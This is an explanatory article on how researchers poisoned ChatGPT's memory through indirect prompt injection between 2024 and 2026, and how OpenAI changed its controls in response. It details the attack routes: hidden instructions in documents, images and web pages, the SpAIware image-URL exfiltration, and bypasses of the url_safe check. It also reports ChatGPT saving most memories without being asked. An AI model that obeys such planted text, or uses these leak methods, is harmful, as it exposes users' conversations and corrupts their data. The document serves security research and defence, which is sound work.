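# How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory controls after researchers showed that memory could be poisoned, 2024 to 2026

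## How ChatGPT remembers users and how false memories get in

ChatGPT can carry information from one conversation to the next, a feature OpenAI calls memory. It began in 2024 as a short list of notes about the user. OpenAI later extended it to past conversations and, in June 2026, to a profile that a background process writes and revises (synthesised memory). Security researchers showed as early as May 2024 that the notes could come from sources other than the user. A web page, file or email that ChatGPT reads for the user can cause it to store a false statement or an instruction, which then affects later chats on other subjects. Content that an attacker gets into memory this way is called poisoned memory.

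### Where the memory sits

The language model inside ChatGPT takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Even within a single chat, software around the model has to supply the earlier messages again with each new one. The model's context window limits how many tokens one request can use, counting both input and output. For one 2024 version of the GPT-4o model, the limit was 128,000 tokens.

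ChatGPT's memory is text that OpenAI stores outside the model and adds to the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation, before anything the user types. In July 2023, OpenAI introduced custom instructions, which let users write down who they were and how they wanted ChatGPT to respond. With memory, which followed in 2024, ChatGPT began to write such notes itself.

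A day after ChatGPT's memory feature appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) published the lines of the system prompt that covered it, which he had obtained by asking ChatGPT to display its own instructions. His blog post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, shares its title with OpenAI's announcement. The lines described a new tool called "bio". A tool is a function that the model uses by writing a message addressed to it, which ordinary software then acts on. According to the description, whatever the model sent to bio would appear in the "model set context" in future conversations.

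The bio tool handled the memory write, the step that adds, changes or deletes what ChatGPT will recall later. Each message sent to the tool became a saved memory, a short text item in a list that the user could open in Settings. The model set context gave the model the whole list at the start of a new chat, so the model did not have to search for anything. In its May 2024 post *ChatGPT*, the security blog Embrace The Red described this context as a section at the end of the system prompt, where the date beside each item did not match the day ChatGPT stored it.

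Users could prompt ChatGPT to save a memory by asking it to remember something. ChatGPT could also save details without being asked. In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card with a jellyfish on it. Two years later, OpenAI wrote in *Dreaming* that saved memories had depended on strong cues, such as an outright instruction to remember a trip. In both cases, the model decided whether to save a memory based on all the text in its context, which could include a document written by someone else.

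### Launch and first controls

OpenAI began testing memory on February 13, 2024 with what it called a small portion of Free and Plus users (Plus is a paid plan for individuals). Fortune (2024) reported that the test group included hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, all Plus users outside Europe and Korea received the feature on April 29, 2024. OpenAI's later accounts give April as the launch date. On September 5, 2024, the company announced that memory was available to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users (Team and Enterprise are plans for organisations). TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new software features, reported that users in the European Union and Korea had gained access by then.

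The February announcement listed these controls:

- A switch in Settings turned memory off, and while it was off ChatGPT neither created nor used memories.
- A list in Settings let users view their saved memories, delete single items or clear them all.
- Users could tell ChatGPT in conversation to forget something.
- A temporary chat neither drew on memories nor added to them.
- A data setting let individual users stop OpenAI from training its models on their chats and memories.
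- OpenAI steered ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked it to.
- The owner of an Enterprise account could turn memory off for the whole organisation.

ChatGPT also showed users a notice when it saved a memory. 9to5Google's report on the April release described a "memory updated" tag above the response. In September, OpenAI attributed the notice to feedback from the earlier test and said users could now open the full list of memories from it.

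Most of these are privacy controls, which help a user who regrets telling ChatGPT something. They were weak against planted memories because a user who kept the feature on, as it was by default, could only inspect and delete memories after ChatGPT had stored them. OpenAI described no step for approving a memory in advance, and no record of whether a memory had come from the user or from a web page. If the user deleted the chat in which a memory arose, the memory stayed in the list until the user deleted it separately.

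### Indirect prompt injection

The usual way to plant a memory is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page, file or email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a year before ChatGPT had its memory feature. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that text invisible to a human visitor could redirect the chatbot. Their list of possible intrusions also includes an injection that persists between sessions because the model copies it into storage. Add-ons could already give ChatGPT such storage at the time.

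A language model cannot simply ignore instructions that come from a web page, because it has no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem by comparing it with an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types a command into a form field that should hold only data. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and the web page as one run of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate,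 nothing in the model's design marks that line as data.

Developers can train a model to give priority to real instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. In David C's view, these measures make attacks less likely to succeed but cannot stop them all, because the underlying technology does not separate instructions from data. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can talk it into misusing. On this view, the dependable safeguards are ordinary, deterministic software that limits what the model can do after it has read something untrusted. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved, though it expects better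 training and faster patching to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Memory makes a successful injection last longer. An ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the context window, so it ends with the chat. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The agent then retrieves the stored item as trusted knowledge, usually with nothing to show where it came from. ChatGPT's 2024 design put stored items in the system prompt, so text from a stranger's web page appeared there next to things the user had really said.

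### Write, recall and harm

An attack through memory has three stages. First, ChatGPT stores the attacker's content, which is the memory write. Then a later chat receives that content, which is the recall. Harm follows if the recalled content steers an answer or causes exfiltration, meaning that the user's data is sent to an outside server without consent. Defences correspond to these stages. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) sorts them into those that act before content enters memory, those that filter what comes out, and those that check a memory just before the system acts on it.

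In a harmless, invented example, a user asks ChatGPT to open a recipe page and adjust a soup to serve six people. The page's owner has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any assistant to remember that the reader dislikes mushrooms. ChatGPT adjusts the recipe and, in the same reply, saves the claim with the bio tool. The user, who likes mushrooms, now has a false saved memory, and the only visible sign of it is a small notice that memory has changed.

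A control at this stage could refuse to run the bio tool once outside content has entered the chat, ask the user to confirm the new memory, or cap the number of items that one reply can add. Embrace The Red recommended measures of all three kinds in May 2024. Unlike filters that look for hostile text, blocking the tool works even if the attack goes unrecognised. Dash and colleagues found such filters inconsistent. Of the four prompt-injection defences they tried on memory-poisoning attempts, the best detected 84 percent of attacks that carried explicit signals, such as a command to remember, but only 42.5 percent of those that read like ordinary facts. A recipe site that worked its false claim into a plausible sentence, with no command, would be in the harder group.

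Three weeks later, the user opens a new chat and asks for a dinner menu. The recipe page is no longer involved, and the attacker does nothing further. OpenAI's software places the saved memories, including the line about mushrooms, in the system prompt. According to OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, the company keeps saved memories until the user deletes them.

This automatic recall helps an attacker. Dash and colleagues tested two AI agents other than ChatGPT, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running the same model. Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool to find a memory. Successfully planted items influenced the follow-up session in an average of 64.7 percent of cases in Hermes and 17.4 percent in OpenClaw. The agents differ in other ways too, so the recall method may not explain the whole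 gap, but ChatGPT's 2024 design resembled that of Hermes.

At recall, a control could withhold doubtful memories or show the user which memories shaped the answer. Withholding is difficult to do well because the filter usually has only a short sentence to judge by then. Bhowmik ran such a filter on ordinary conversations with no attack. It dropped 2.2 percent of the memories it examined, and an auditor who reviewed 50 of those decisions found that the content of the memory justified only two. A note that somebody dislikes mushrooms looks the same whether it is true or planted. To tell the difference, the system would need a record of where the note came from, which it has to make when it saves the note.

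In the example, the false memory leads ChatGPT to leave mushrooms out of a menu. It could also affect a restaurant search, since ChatGPT may use remembered dietary preferences to word its queries, according to *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current guide to the feature. These effects do little harm, but a planted preference for a particular lender or medicine would work the same way, and the user would have as little reason to suspect it.

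Exfiltration also requires the planted item to be an instruction to pass on what the user types, and ChatGPT must have some way to contact an outside server. A control at this last stage can block that contact or ask the user before data leaves, and it works even if the item has already been written to memory and recalled. It can't stop a steered answer like the menu, which reaches the user the same way a correct answer does and creates no outgoing traffic to block.

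The stages can also fail independently. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 planted items through 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, again built on OpenClaw and Hermes. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2 percent of all cases. In 59.6 percent of those, the agent recalled it, adopted it and produced the intended damage, so the whole chain succeeded in 50.3 percent of all cases. Showing that ChatGPT stored a false memory is therefore weaker evidence than showing that the memory later affected its behaviour. But if OpenAI blocks the harm and still allows the write, the false item stays in the list and may influence answers. Chen and colleagues also had the agents clean up, which succeeded in only 56.1 percent of the poisoned cases. Success meant removing or neutralising the planted content and keeping every legitimate memory they were supposed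 to preserve. The ChatGPT user in the mushroom example could remove the false memory without losing others by deleting one line in Settings, if they noticed it.

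## The May 2024 report of planted memories

In May 2024, weeks after ChatGPT's memory reached Plus users, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who runs the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI that third-party content could write to a user's saved memories. He had tested three sources: a document in a connected cloud drive, an uploaded image, and a web page opened with ChatGPT's browsing tool. All three produced false memories, though the web page took some work. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

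### The tests

The document route was the newest, because ChatGPT had just gained the ability to read files in Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. Rehberger noticed the feature only the day before he wrote his post. He put a list of things to remember in a Google Doc and referred to it in a chat. ChatGPT saved every bullet point as a separate memory, then recalled and used them in a new chat. The document contained only the instructions, so anyone who opened it would have seen them. For a video, Rehberger hid the instructions inside a longer document, and the attack still worked. According to a news report quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), the planted claims included that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat.

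Rehberger got the image attack working first. When the user asks ChatGPT to analyse a picture, ChatGPT follows instructions in the picture and saves memories. He reported no resistance on either route and gave no success rate.

Planting memories through browsing was harder. ChatGPT fetched the page from Rehberger's server but did not call the bio tool, although similar pages had easily misled it the year before. He then tried tying the memory write to a second tool that ChatGPT called more readily, which worked "at least 2-3 times". Delaying the write until a later turn also worked a few times but was unreliable. Embrace The Red's follow-up post, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, reports web pages that added or deleted memories in close to 100 percent of attempts. Rehberger had changed only the wording and described the methods as unsophisticated. These demonstrations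 come from one researcher, who gave no count of trials, so they show that the attacks were possible but only roughly how reliable they were.

Rehberger also created dozens of false memories in one go, and used a simple injection to delete everything ChatGPT had stored. A user who reads through the list may spot a false memory, but deletions are harder to notice because the list doesn't show what was removed.

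### Why browsing resisted

At first Rehberger suspected that a fixed rule in OpenAI's software disabled tools once a chat included a web page. But when he reworded the page, ChatGPT read it and called the bio tool in the same chat. He concluded that the protection was probably in the language model layer and guessed that OpenAI was using a second model to check text for instructions.

The first part of this reasoning is sound, because one success is enough to disprove a blanket rule. The guess about a second model is weaker, because Rehberger was working from outside OpenAI and could not tell whether it had added a checking model or retrained the main one. The difference is small for an attacker, because either model would be judging text that the attacker can keep rewriting. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that one of his web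 pages stopped working in July 2024 and that he found a way around that too.

Rehberger inferred the browsing protection from ChatGPT's behaviour, so no evidence links it to a particular security report. He asked why OpenAI had not given documents and images any protection.

### Safety issue or security vulnerability

Rehberger wrote that he would have liked to understand why OpenAI closed the report. The most likely explanation is in the rules of the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. When the programme opened in 2023, TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the rules, which excluded problems with the content of model prompts and responses unless they also had a "directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI explained that model safety issues are not separate bugs it can fix directly and often need substantial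 research. It asked researchers to report them through a different form.

The cause of the planted memories fits that description, since ChatGPT saved them by following instructions in a document, a weakness that no single patch removes. The May report also described no break-in or stolen data. The bio tool carried out the model's commands, and the user could open the memory list and delete the planted entries.

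Rehberger objected that an outsider could change what a user's account contained, and that the change would reach every later chat. Security specialists treat unauthorised changes to data as a breach of integrity, even when nothing leaks. In his follow-up, Rehberger matched the attack to three of the top ten risks for language model applications listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, also called the flaw a vulnerability. The user was the victim of this attack, unlike in typical model safety issues such as jailbreaks, where users themselves try to get forbidden answers.

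It is better to call it a vulnerability, because OpenAI's main reason for the exclusion doesn't apply to the memory write. OpenAI could not guarantee that a web page would never mislead the model, but it could have stopped the bio tool from running in any chat that contained a web page, which would have been a discrete change to ordinary software.

After the ticket was closed, Rehberger filed a second report in June 2024, in which a planted memory sent the user's later chats to an outside server. That report showed the verifiable impact the bounty rules required, and in September OpenAI fixed the channel through which the data left. But as Embrace The Red stated at the time, a website or an untrusted document could still store arbitrary memories. In 2025, the security company Tenable found another route from web content to memory, which *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*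 lists as unpatched.

OpenAI now has a programme for reports like the one from May 2024. In March 2026, it announced a Safety Bug Bounty for issues that pose real risks but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Rehberger's later web pages would have met that threshold, but his first browsing attempts might not have. It is less clear whether a false memory in an ordinary chat would qualify, since the announcement is about agentic products such as ChatGPT Agent and the browser. OpenAI did not link the programme to his report.

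### The controls Rehberger proposed

Rehberger recommended four changes to how ChatGPT handled its tools. In October 2026, OpenAI's guide to memory described none of them for saved memories. OpenAI may have unpublished internal checks, but users cannot know about or rely on them.

Rehberger's follow-up outlined how software could prevent automatic tool calls after untrusted content enters a chat. The software would label each piece of text by how far it could be trusted, track where it went, and lower the trust level of the whole chat once a web page had entered. He noted that some risk would remain, because a model sometimes calls a tool by mistake even without an attacker. OpenAI never documented such a rule for the bio tool, though the later barriers around connected apps that Tenable and Radware tested come closest to it.

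**User confirmation.** OpenAI already let people who built custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) flag an action so that ChatGPT asked the user before carrying it out. Rehberger welcomed the flag but found that the request did not show users clearly what was about to happen. OpenAI documented no equivalent for its own memory tool. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, about a 2023 attack that reached private data through an add-on, warned that an attacker could tell ChatGPT to click a confirmation link placed in the chat. Confirmation can therefore protect against planted memories only if the model cannot operate it, as with a button in the app.

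ChatGPT limited the total amount of saved memory, but this did not stop dozens of items from being added at once. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* describes the "memory full" message that users saw when they reached the limit, and the automatic prioritisation that OpenAI later introduced to ease the problem. A limit on the total may even help an attacker, because false items can take up space that the user's own memories need.

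**Confirmation before mass deletion** would inconvenience users the least of the four, because they seldom want to erase everything. OpenAI's guide mentions a version history for saved memories on some plans, which might help someone see what was deleted but doesn't make ChatGPT ask first. According to the guide, OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but the guide mentions no way to restore memories from them.

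### Noticing a planted memory afterwards

Without these controls, users depended on the "Memory updated" notice and the list in Settings, both of which predated Rehberger's report. Thurrott (2024), a technology news site, quoted OpenAI's announcement of the notice on April 29, so the notice was not a response to the May disclosure, though it helped against planted memories.

Rehberger considered the notice the main sign that something was wrong, and he advised users to click on it and read what ChatGPT had stored. That could work well against his cruder attacks, since dozens of new items about the Matrix are hard to miss. A single plausible item would be harder to spot, especially if ChatGPT often saves things that nobody asked it to save.

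In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT records of 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested and donated their own data. The records contained 2,050 memory writes, from 65 of the participants. For each write, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4 percent, contained a request. ChatGPT made the other 96 percent of writes without being asked.

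A second study found almost the same share in a very different group. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory writes from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and found no request in 95.36 percent of the writes. Both teams used keyword searches, which miss a request if the user words it unusually or made it earlier in the chat, so the true share may be a little lower. Even so, the findings conflict with one of OpenAI's help pages, which describes saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember.

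Memories that ChatGPT saves without being asked are usually not false. When Dash, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the memories with each user's history, it rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased and only 4 percent as unsupported. But these memories are so common that the notice is a poor warning. If nearly every notice concerns something the user never asked ChatGPT to save, another one gives users no reason for suspicion and little reason to keep clicking.

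In their own tests, Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT did not always notify users when it saved or updated a saved memory, although OpenAI states on its help pages that it does. They could not measure how often the notice was missing, because the donated data did not allow them to check for notices.

The list in Settings is more dependable in one respect, since a user can open it at any time. But the user has to think to check it and then recognise which items are false. Memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", according to OpenAI's launch announcement, so the user could not trace a strange item back to its chat. Since the change to synthesised memory in June 2026, most users see a summary by default and have to switch back to the older system to see individual items.

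### What confirmation would cost

The same two studies indicate roughly how often ChatGPT would interrupt people if it asked before every memory write. Dash, Wu and colleagues found one write for every 11 user messages, but this overstates the frequency because they counted only conversations in which ChatGPT had saved at least one memory. Zaman and Hoque's data show one write for every 154 messages. This probably understates the frequency, because their 1,086,489 messages include those from users with no memories and go back to each person's first use of ChatGPT.

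Participants with memories averaged about 32 writes each in the first study and about nine in the second, over the whole period the records cover. Most people could put up with that many questions.

The greater drawback is likely to be that users would read the requests less carefully. Almost all of the requests would concern harmless and accurate memories, and a user who has approved 30 of them may approve the next without reading it. Neither study tested how people respond to such requests, so the size of this effect in ChatGPT is unknown, but the risk suggests that asking every time would be the wrong design.

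Rehberger made a narrower recommendation, that ChatGPT ask users before running a tool under unsafe conditions, such as after an outside document had entered the chat. Users would see fewer requests, and each would be a real warning. These studies do not include a count of the writes that followed a web page, file or email, so the reduction can't be estimated from them.

Blocking all such writes would remove the need to ask, but it would also prevent some memories that people want. In one case that Dash, Wu and colleagues describe, a participant uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the participant's name. The name was not in the message, so it had probably come from the file. A block would have stopped ChatGPT from saving it, but with a confirmation step the participant could have kept it by pressing a button.

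Zaman and Hoque propose that when ChatGPT saves health details, it show a short message in the chat with exactly what it has saved and buttons to undo or edit it. This is less work for the user than having to answer a question before the chat can continue, but it protects less well against an attacker because a false memory takes effect unless the user reacts.

OpenAI could instead leave the decision to the model and train it to be more careful, as it already does with sensitive information. Yet 7 percent of the memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* contained data that European law specially protects, most often about health. That is roughly 140 memories. Participants had asked for only 84 memories of any kind, so ChatGPT must have saved at least 50 or so of the sensitive ones unasked, even though no attacker was trying to get them saved. The count of sensitive memories is approximate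 because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators 74 percent of the time.

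## The url_safe image check and the macOS attack of 2024

The attack that Rehberger reported in June 2024 sent the user's chats out of ChatGPT's macOS app through images that the app loaded automatically. OpenAI had known about this channel since April 2023 and had partly closed it that December with a check called url_safe, but the macOS app didn't run the check.

### How an image can carry data out

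ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses plain characters to mark headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes a web address, and the app fetches the image from the server at that address without waiting for a click. The server receives the full address, including any text added to the end. If hidden instructions on a web page make the model add a summary of the chat to the address, whoever runs the server can read the summary in its log. The image can be too small to see, since it only has to trigger the request.

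Roman Samoilenko found this weakness in ChatGPT in late March 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described his method, in which a website added instructions to any text the user copied from it, and the user unknowingly pasted them into ChatGPT. Rehberger found the weakness independently a few days later. His post *ChatGPT Plugins* showed that the instructions could also arrive without pasting if the user had installed a plugin, an add-on that let ChatGPT fetch outside content such as a web page or video transcript, because the fetched text could contain them.

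### OpenAI's refusal and Microsoft's fix

Rehberger reported the weakness in Bing Chat to Microsoft on April 8, 2023, and the one in ChatGPT to OpenAI the next day. After some discussion, OpenAI told him that loading images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* gives the formal decision as "won't fix".

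Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had fixed Bing Chat. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the fix was at least partly a Content-Security-Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page. Microsoft's policy let the browser load images from only four domains, all part of bing.com. The browser blocks requests to any other server whatever the model writes, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Outsiders can also read the policy to see exactly what it allows.

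Such a policy fails if an attacker can collect data on one of the permitted domains. Google's chatbot Bard accepted images from every address under google.com, and Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger got around the policy with a script on Google's servers. In January 2026, Willison wrote about the email program Superhuman, whose AI assistant had leaked messages because its policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Anyone can create a form on that domain, and Google Forms stored the data that arrived in the image address. Microsoft's short list gave attackers much less opportunity to do this.

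Anthropic chose a different fix for its chatbot Claude. Within two weeks of Rehberger's July 2023 report, it stopped loading images automatically and made users click "Show Image" first, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Clicking can still leak data, but this no longer happens silently.

OpenAI's delay made a strict list of domains harder to adopt. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* noted in 2023 that more and more plugins relied on ChatGPT showing images from anywhere. Rehberger thought a fix would have been easy in April.

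### The December 2023 check

OpenAI introduced the url_safe check in December 2023, eight months after Rehberger's report. The day before he noticed it, he had given a live demonstration in which a volunteer's chat still reached his server. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, when an answer in the web version of ChatGPT contained an image, the user's browser sent the image's address to an OpenAI server and loaded the image only if the server replied that the address was safe. The public-address rule later replaced this check.

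Rehberger had to guess the criteria from the results. He tried 36 image addresses on his own website, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. Since all 36 were on the same site, the check evidently did more than compare the domain with a list, but he could not tell why the image for "a" passed and the one for "d" failed. An attacker could use the addresses that passed to spell out text one image at a time. Rehberger sent the word "hi" to his server this way.

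This kind of leak is slow, and a run of strange images might alert the user or show up in OpenAI's logs. Rehberger suggested capping the number of images in an answer. He spent only a morning on these tests, which showed that the check could let data through but not how often other addresses would have passed. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) called OpenAI's approach "half-baked" and expected attackers to get past it by hiding data in subdomains or file names.

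### Apps without the check

OpenAI's server checked an address only when an app requested it, so OpenAI had to build the request into each app separately. When OpenAI added url_safe to the web version, Rehberger found that the current iOS app lacked the check. Embrace The Red later reported that the macOS and Android apps also shipped without it. According to The Decoder, the macOS app became available to all users in June 2024. Rehberger had publicly warned six months earlier that each app would need its own fix.

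Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had put the check in the apps for speed. ChatGPT sends an answer to the app piece by piece as the model writes it, and checking images on the server first could delay the text. He still thought the check belonged on the server. Removing unsafe images there, before sending the answer, would have protected every app, including those not yet released.

Microsoft's method would not have closed this gap by itself. A Content-Security-Policy is an instruction to a web browser, and an app that fetches images with its own code does not have to follow it.

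### Which addresses passed

Soon after ChatGPT's memory appeared, the security company Imperva gave a clearer account of the criteria in *From ChatBot To SpyBot*. Imperva said the server approved an address if it matched any part of the text the user had supplied, including custom instructions. The reasoning is that an address already in the conversation can't contain anything the model has just added. A domain with nothing after it always passed, even without a match, as did subdomains of google.com and almost any address at openai.com.

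This rule does not easily explain Rehberger's result of nine out of 36, because addresses that differ in a single character should all pass if they are all in the conversation. OpenAI may have changed the check in the meantime, or it may have used further tests that Imperva did not detect.

The rule also has a basic flaw. An attacker can place several addresses in the conversation and have the model choose among them according to what the user has said. Every address passes the check because it already appears in the conversation, but the model's choice leaks information. A choice among N addresses conveys log₂ N bits, so with 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each image can leak one character, or about 5.2 bits. Imperva found several ways to leak data despite the check, including this one, but concluded that stealing large amounts undetected had become significantly harder.

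Gregory Schwartzman, a computer scientist at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, found the same flaw in ChatGPT's browsing tool, which opened an address only if it appeared in the prompt. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024), he hid instructions in long code of the kind a user might paste into ChatGPT for help. The instructions made ChatGPT open one of six addresses depending on the user's age, which it could take from the chat or from memory. ChatGPT also accepted shortened forms of a listed address, which he used to send a postal code digit by digit. His experiments used browsing, but he notes, crediting Rehberger, that the techniques can also be used with images.

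ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited Schwartzman's method to ten characters at a time, enough for a postal code or a short password. Memory makes this limit matter less because the attacker does not have to get everything at once. Schwartzman describes a version in which one injection has ChatGPT save the user's age whenever it comes up, and another sends it out a month later. He reported his findings through OpenAI's bug bounty, which judged them "non applicable".

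### SpAIware

In the summer of 2024, the macOS app did not check images, so an attacker did not need to send data one character at a time. Rehberger combined the missing check with the planted memories he had reported in May and called the resulting attack SpAIware.

The attack began when a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document with hidden instructions. These made ChatGPT save a new instruction to its memory, which was to include an image in every answer and put the conversation into the image's address. ChatGPT followed this instruction in each later chat, and the attacker's server received both the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies. In Rehberger's video the image is invisible, so the user sees a normal conversation.

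Lasting leaks from ChatGPT were possible before memory existed. In 2023, Rehberger showed that custom instructions could make ChatGPT attach such an image to every answer. Imperva described how an attacker might change a user's custom instructions by using flaws in the ChatGPT website to take over a logged-in session. The stolen access expired after about two and a half days, but the altered instructions would remain. With memory, the attacker no longer had to take over the session, because ChatGPT itself would store the instruction after reading a page.

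Rehberger reported the complete attack, with a video, in June 2024. OpenAI fixed it in September, in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, and Rehberger presented the attack on September 20 at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference. Mac users with memory turned on were exposed for around three months between the report and the fix. Rehberger demonstrated the attack, but neither he nor The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* reported any real victims.

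OpenAI's *ChatGPT macOS app release notes* contain no entry between August 6 and October 30, 2024, and neither of those entries mentions the fix. Only Rehberger, who thanked OpenAI for the fix, and news coverage connect it to his report. The connection is convincing because the update closed the exact channel he had reported. A Mac user who relied on OpenAI's notes would not have known that an older version of the app could leak conversations.

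### What the September 2024 fix changed

The fix added url_safe to the apps that lacked it. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* names both iOS and macOS, so iPhone users had waited nine months longer than web users. Rehberger gave no date for Android. The check ran inside the app, so it protected people only after they installed the update.

OpenAI did not change how ChatGPT saved memories, and Rehberger answered "No" to the question of whether it had fixed memory injection. A spyware memory saved before the update would stay in the list and continue to reach the model in every chat, although the updated app would block most of the images it called for.

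The apps also inherited url_safe's weaknesses. In early October 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI about several ways around it, including a cloud storage domain that became the basis of a data-leak method he published in 2025. He had also found that the check accepted GitHub, a site where programmers share code and anyone can post text. In his demonstration, a planted memory made ChatGPT open a GitHub page at the start of new conversations and follow the instructions there. He could then change what ChatGPT did by posting new text, without attacking the user again. He had it rename the user in memory and generate an image based on the false memories he planted.

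Rehberger could not use GitHub to steal data in this setup because he could not see the site's traffic logs. He needed the storage domain, whose customers can read the logs of their own accounts. The GitHub demonstration still matters for judging the September fix because it shows an outsider controlling ChatGPT through memory after OpenAI had closed the image channel on macOS.

### The case for closing the exit first

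OpenAI had good reasons to fix the image leak first. The worst harm anyone had demonstrated was an attacker receiving every future conversation, and the web version already had the remedy, the url_safe check. If OpenAI had only blocked memory writes, the macOS app would still have leaked any chat in which ChatGPT read a malicious page.

*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists other ways to extract data besides images: automatic link previews, links that the user clicks and tools that contact other servers. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that ChatGPT could still be made to leak made-up personal data in a URL it requested with its web tool. If outside content can plant a memory, an attacker can use that memory to send data through any new channel that someone finds.

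In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT still automatically loaded images from web pages it had summarised. The security company Permiso, which discovered this, warned that the requests gave an attacker the user's IP address and browser details, and that an attacker could use a page to put fake security alerts and phishing links in the summary. Permiso did not report that chat content leaked this way. An image address copied unchanged from a page contains nothing from the conversation, but fetching the image still shows the server's operator that someone is reading.

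Exit controls can't stop a steered answer either, as in the mushroom example. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* sorts attacks by whether they breach confidentiality, integrity or availability (keeping a service usable). SpAIware breached confidentiality, while a false memory breaches integrity. Rehberger had also planted a memory that made ChatGPT refuse all further requests, which breached availability. The paper's advice to avoid loading images from untrusted domains appears only under confidentiality.

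A stricter version of the exit control would also take stored memory into account. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models SpAIware in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. Dongol compares an AI agent with a copy that does the same task but never obeys outside content. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the copy would not also reveal. In the model, the app blocks images once the agent has read a web page, but it allows them again in the next conversation and treats stored memory as trustworthy. That conversation loads the planted instruction from memory while images are allowed, and the data leaks. The real macOS app was weaker still, since it never blocked images. Dongol proves that if the app instead treats memory as outside content, so that loading it blocks both images and new memory writes, instructions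 relying on those two tools cannot add a leak.

ChatGPT loaded saved memories at the start of every chat, so under this rule, users who kept the feature on would have had no automatically loaded images and could not have saved anything new. Dongol acknowledges that a system that blocks everything counts as secure by his definition, and that developers have to check separately whether it can still do its job. A less restrictive rule would block memory writes after the agent has read outside content and treat whatever is already stored as trusted. This is close to what Rehberger had asked for in May 2024, but the model does not represent how a write changes the memory, so it can't be used to evaluate this rule.

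Dongol's proof also covers only leaks. He excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, so an assistant that met his standard could still recommend a particular lender because a web page had planted the preference.

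## Chat-history reference and the leak of past conversations in 2025

In October 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI about more ways to bypass url_safe. At the time, hidden instructions could leak the current chat and the user's saved memories. In April 2025, OpenAI added a second kind of memory, chat-history reference, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations even if it saved no memories from them. Some of the reported bypasses still worked, so hidden instructions could also leak what the user had typed in other chats. Rehberger published this attack on August 1, 2025.

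### The April 2025 launch

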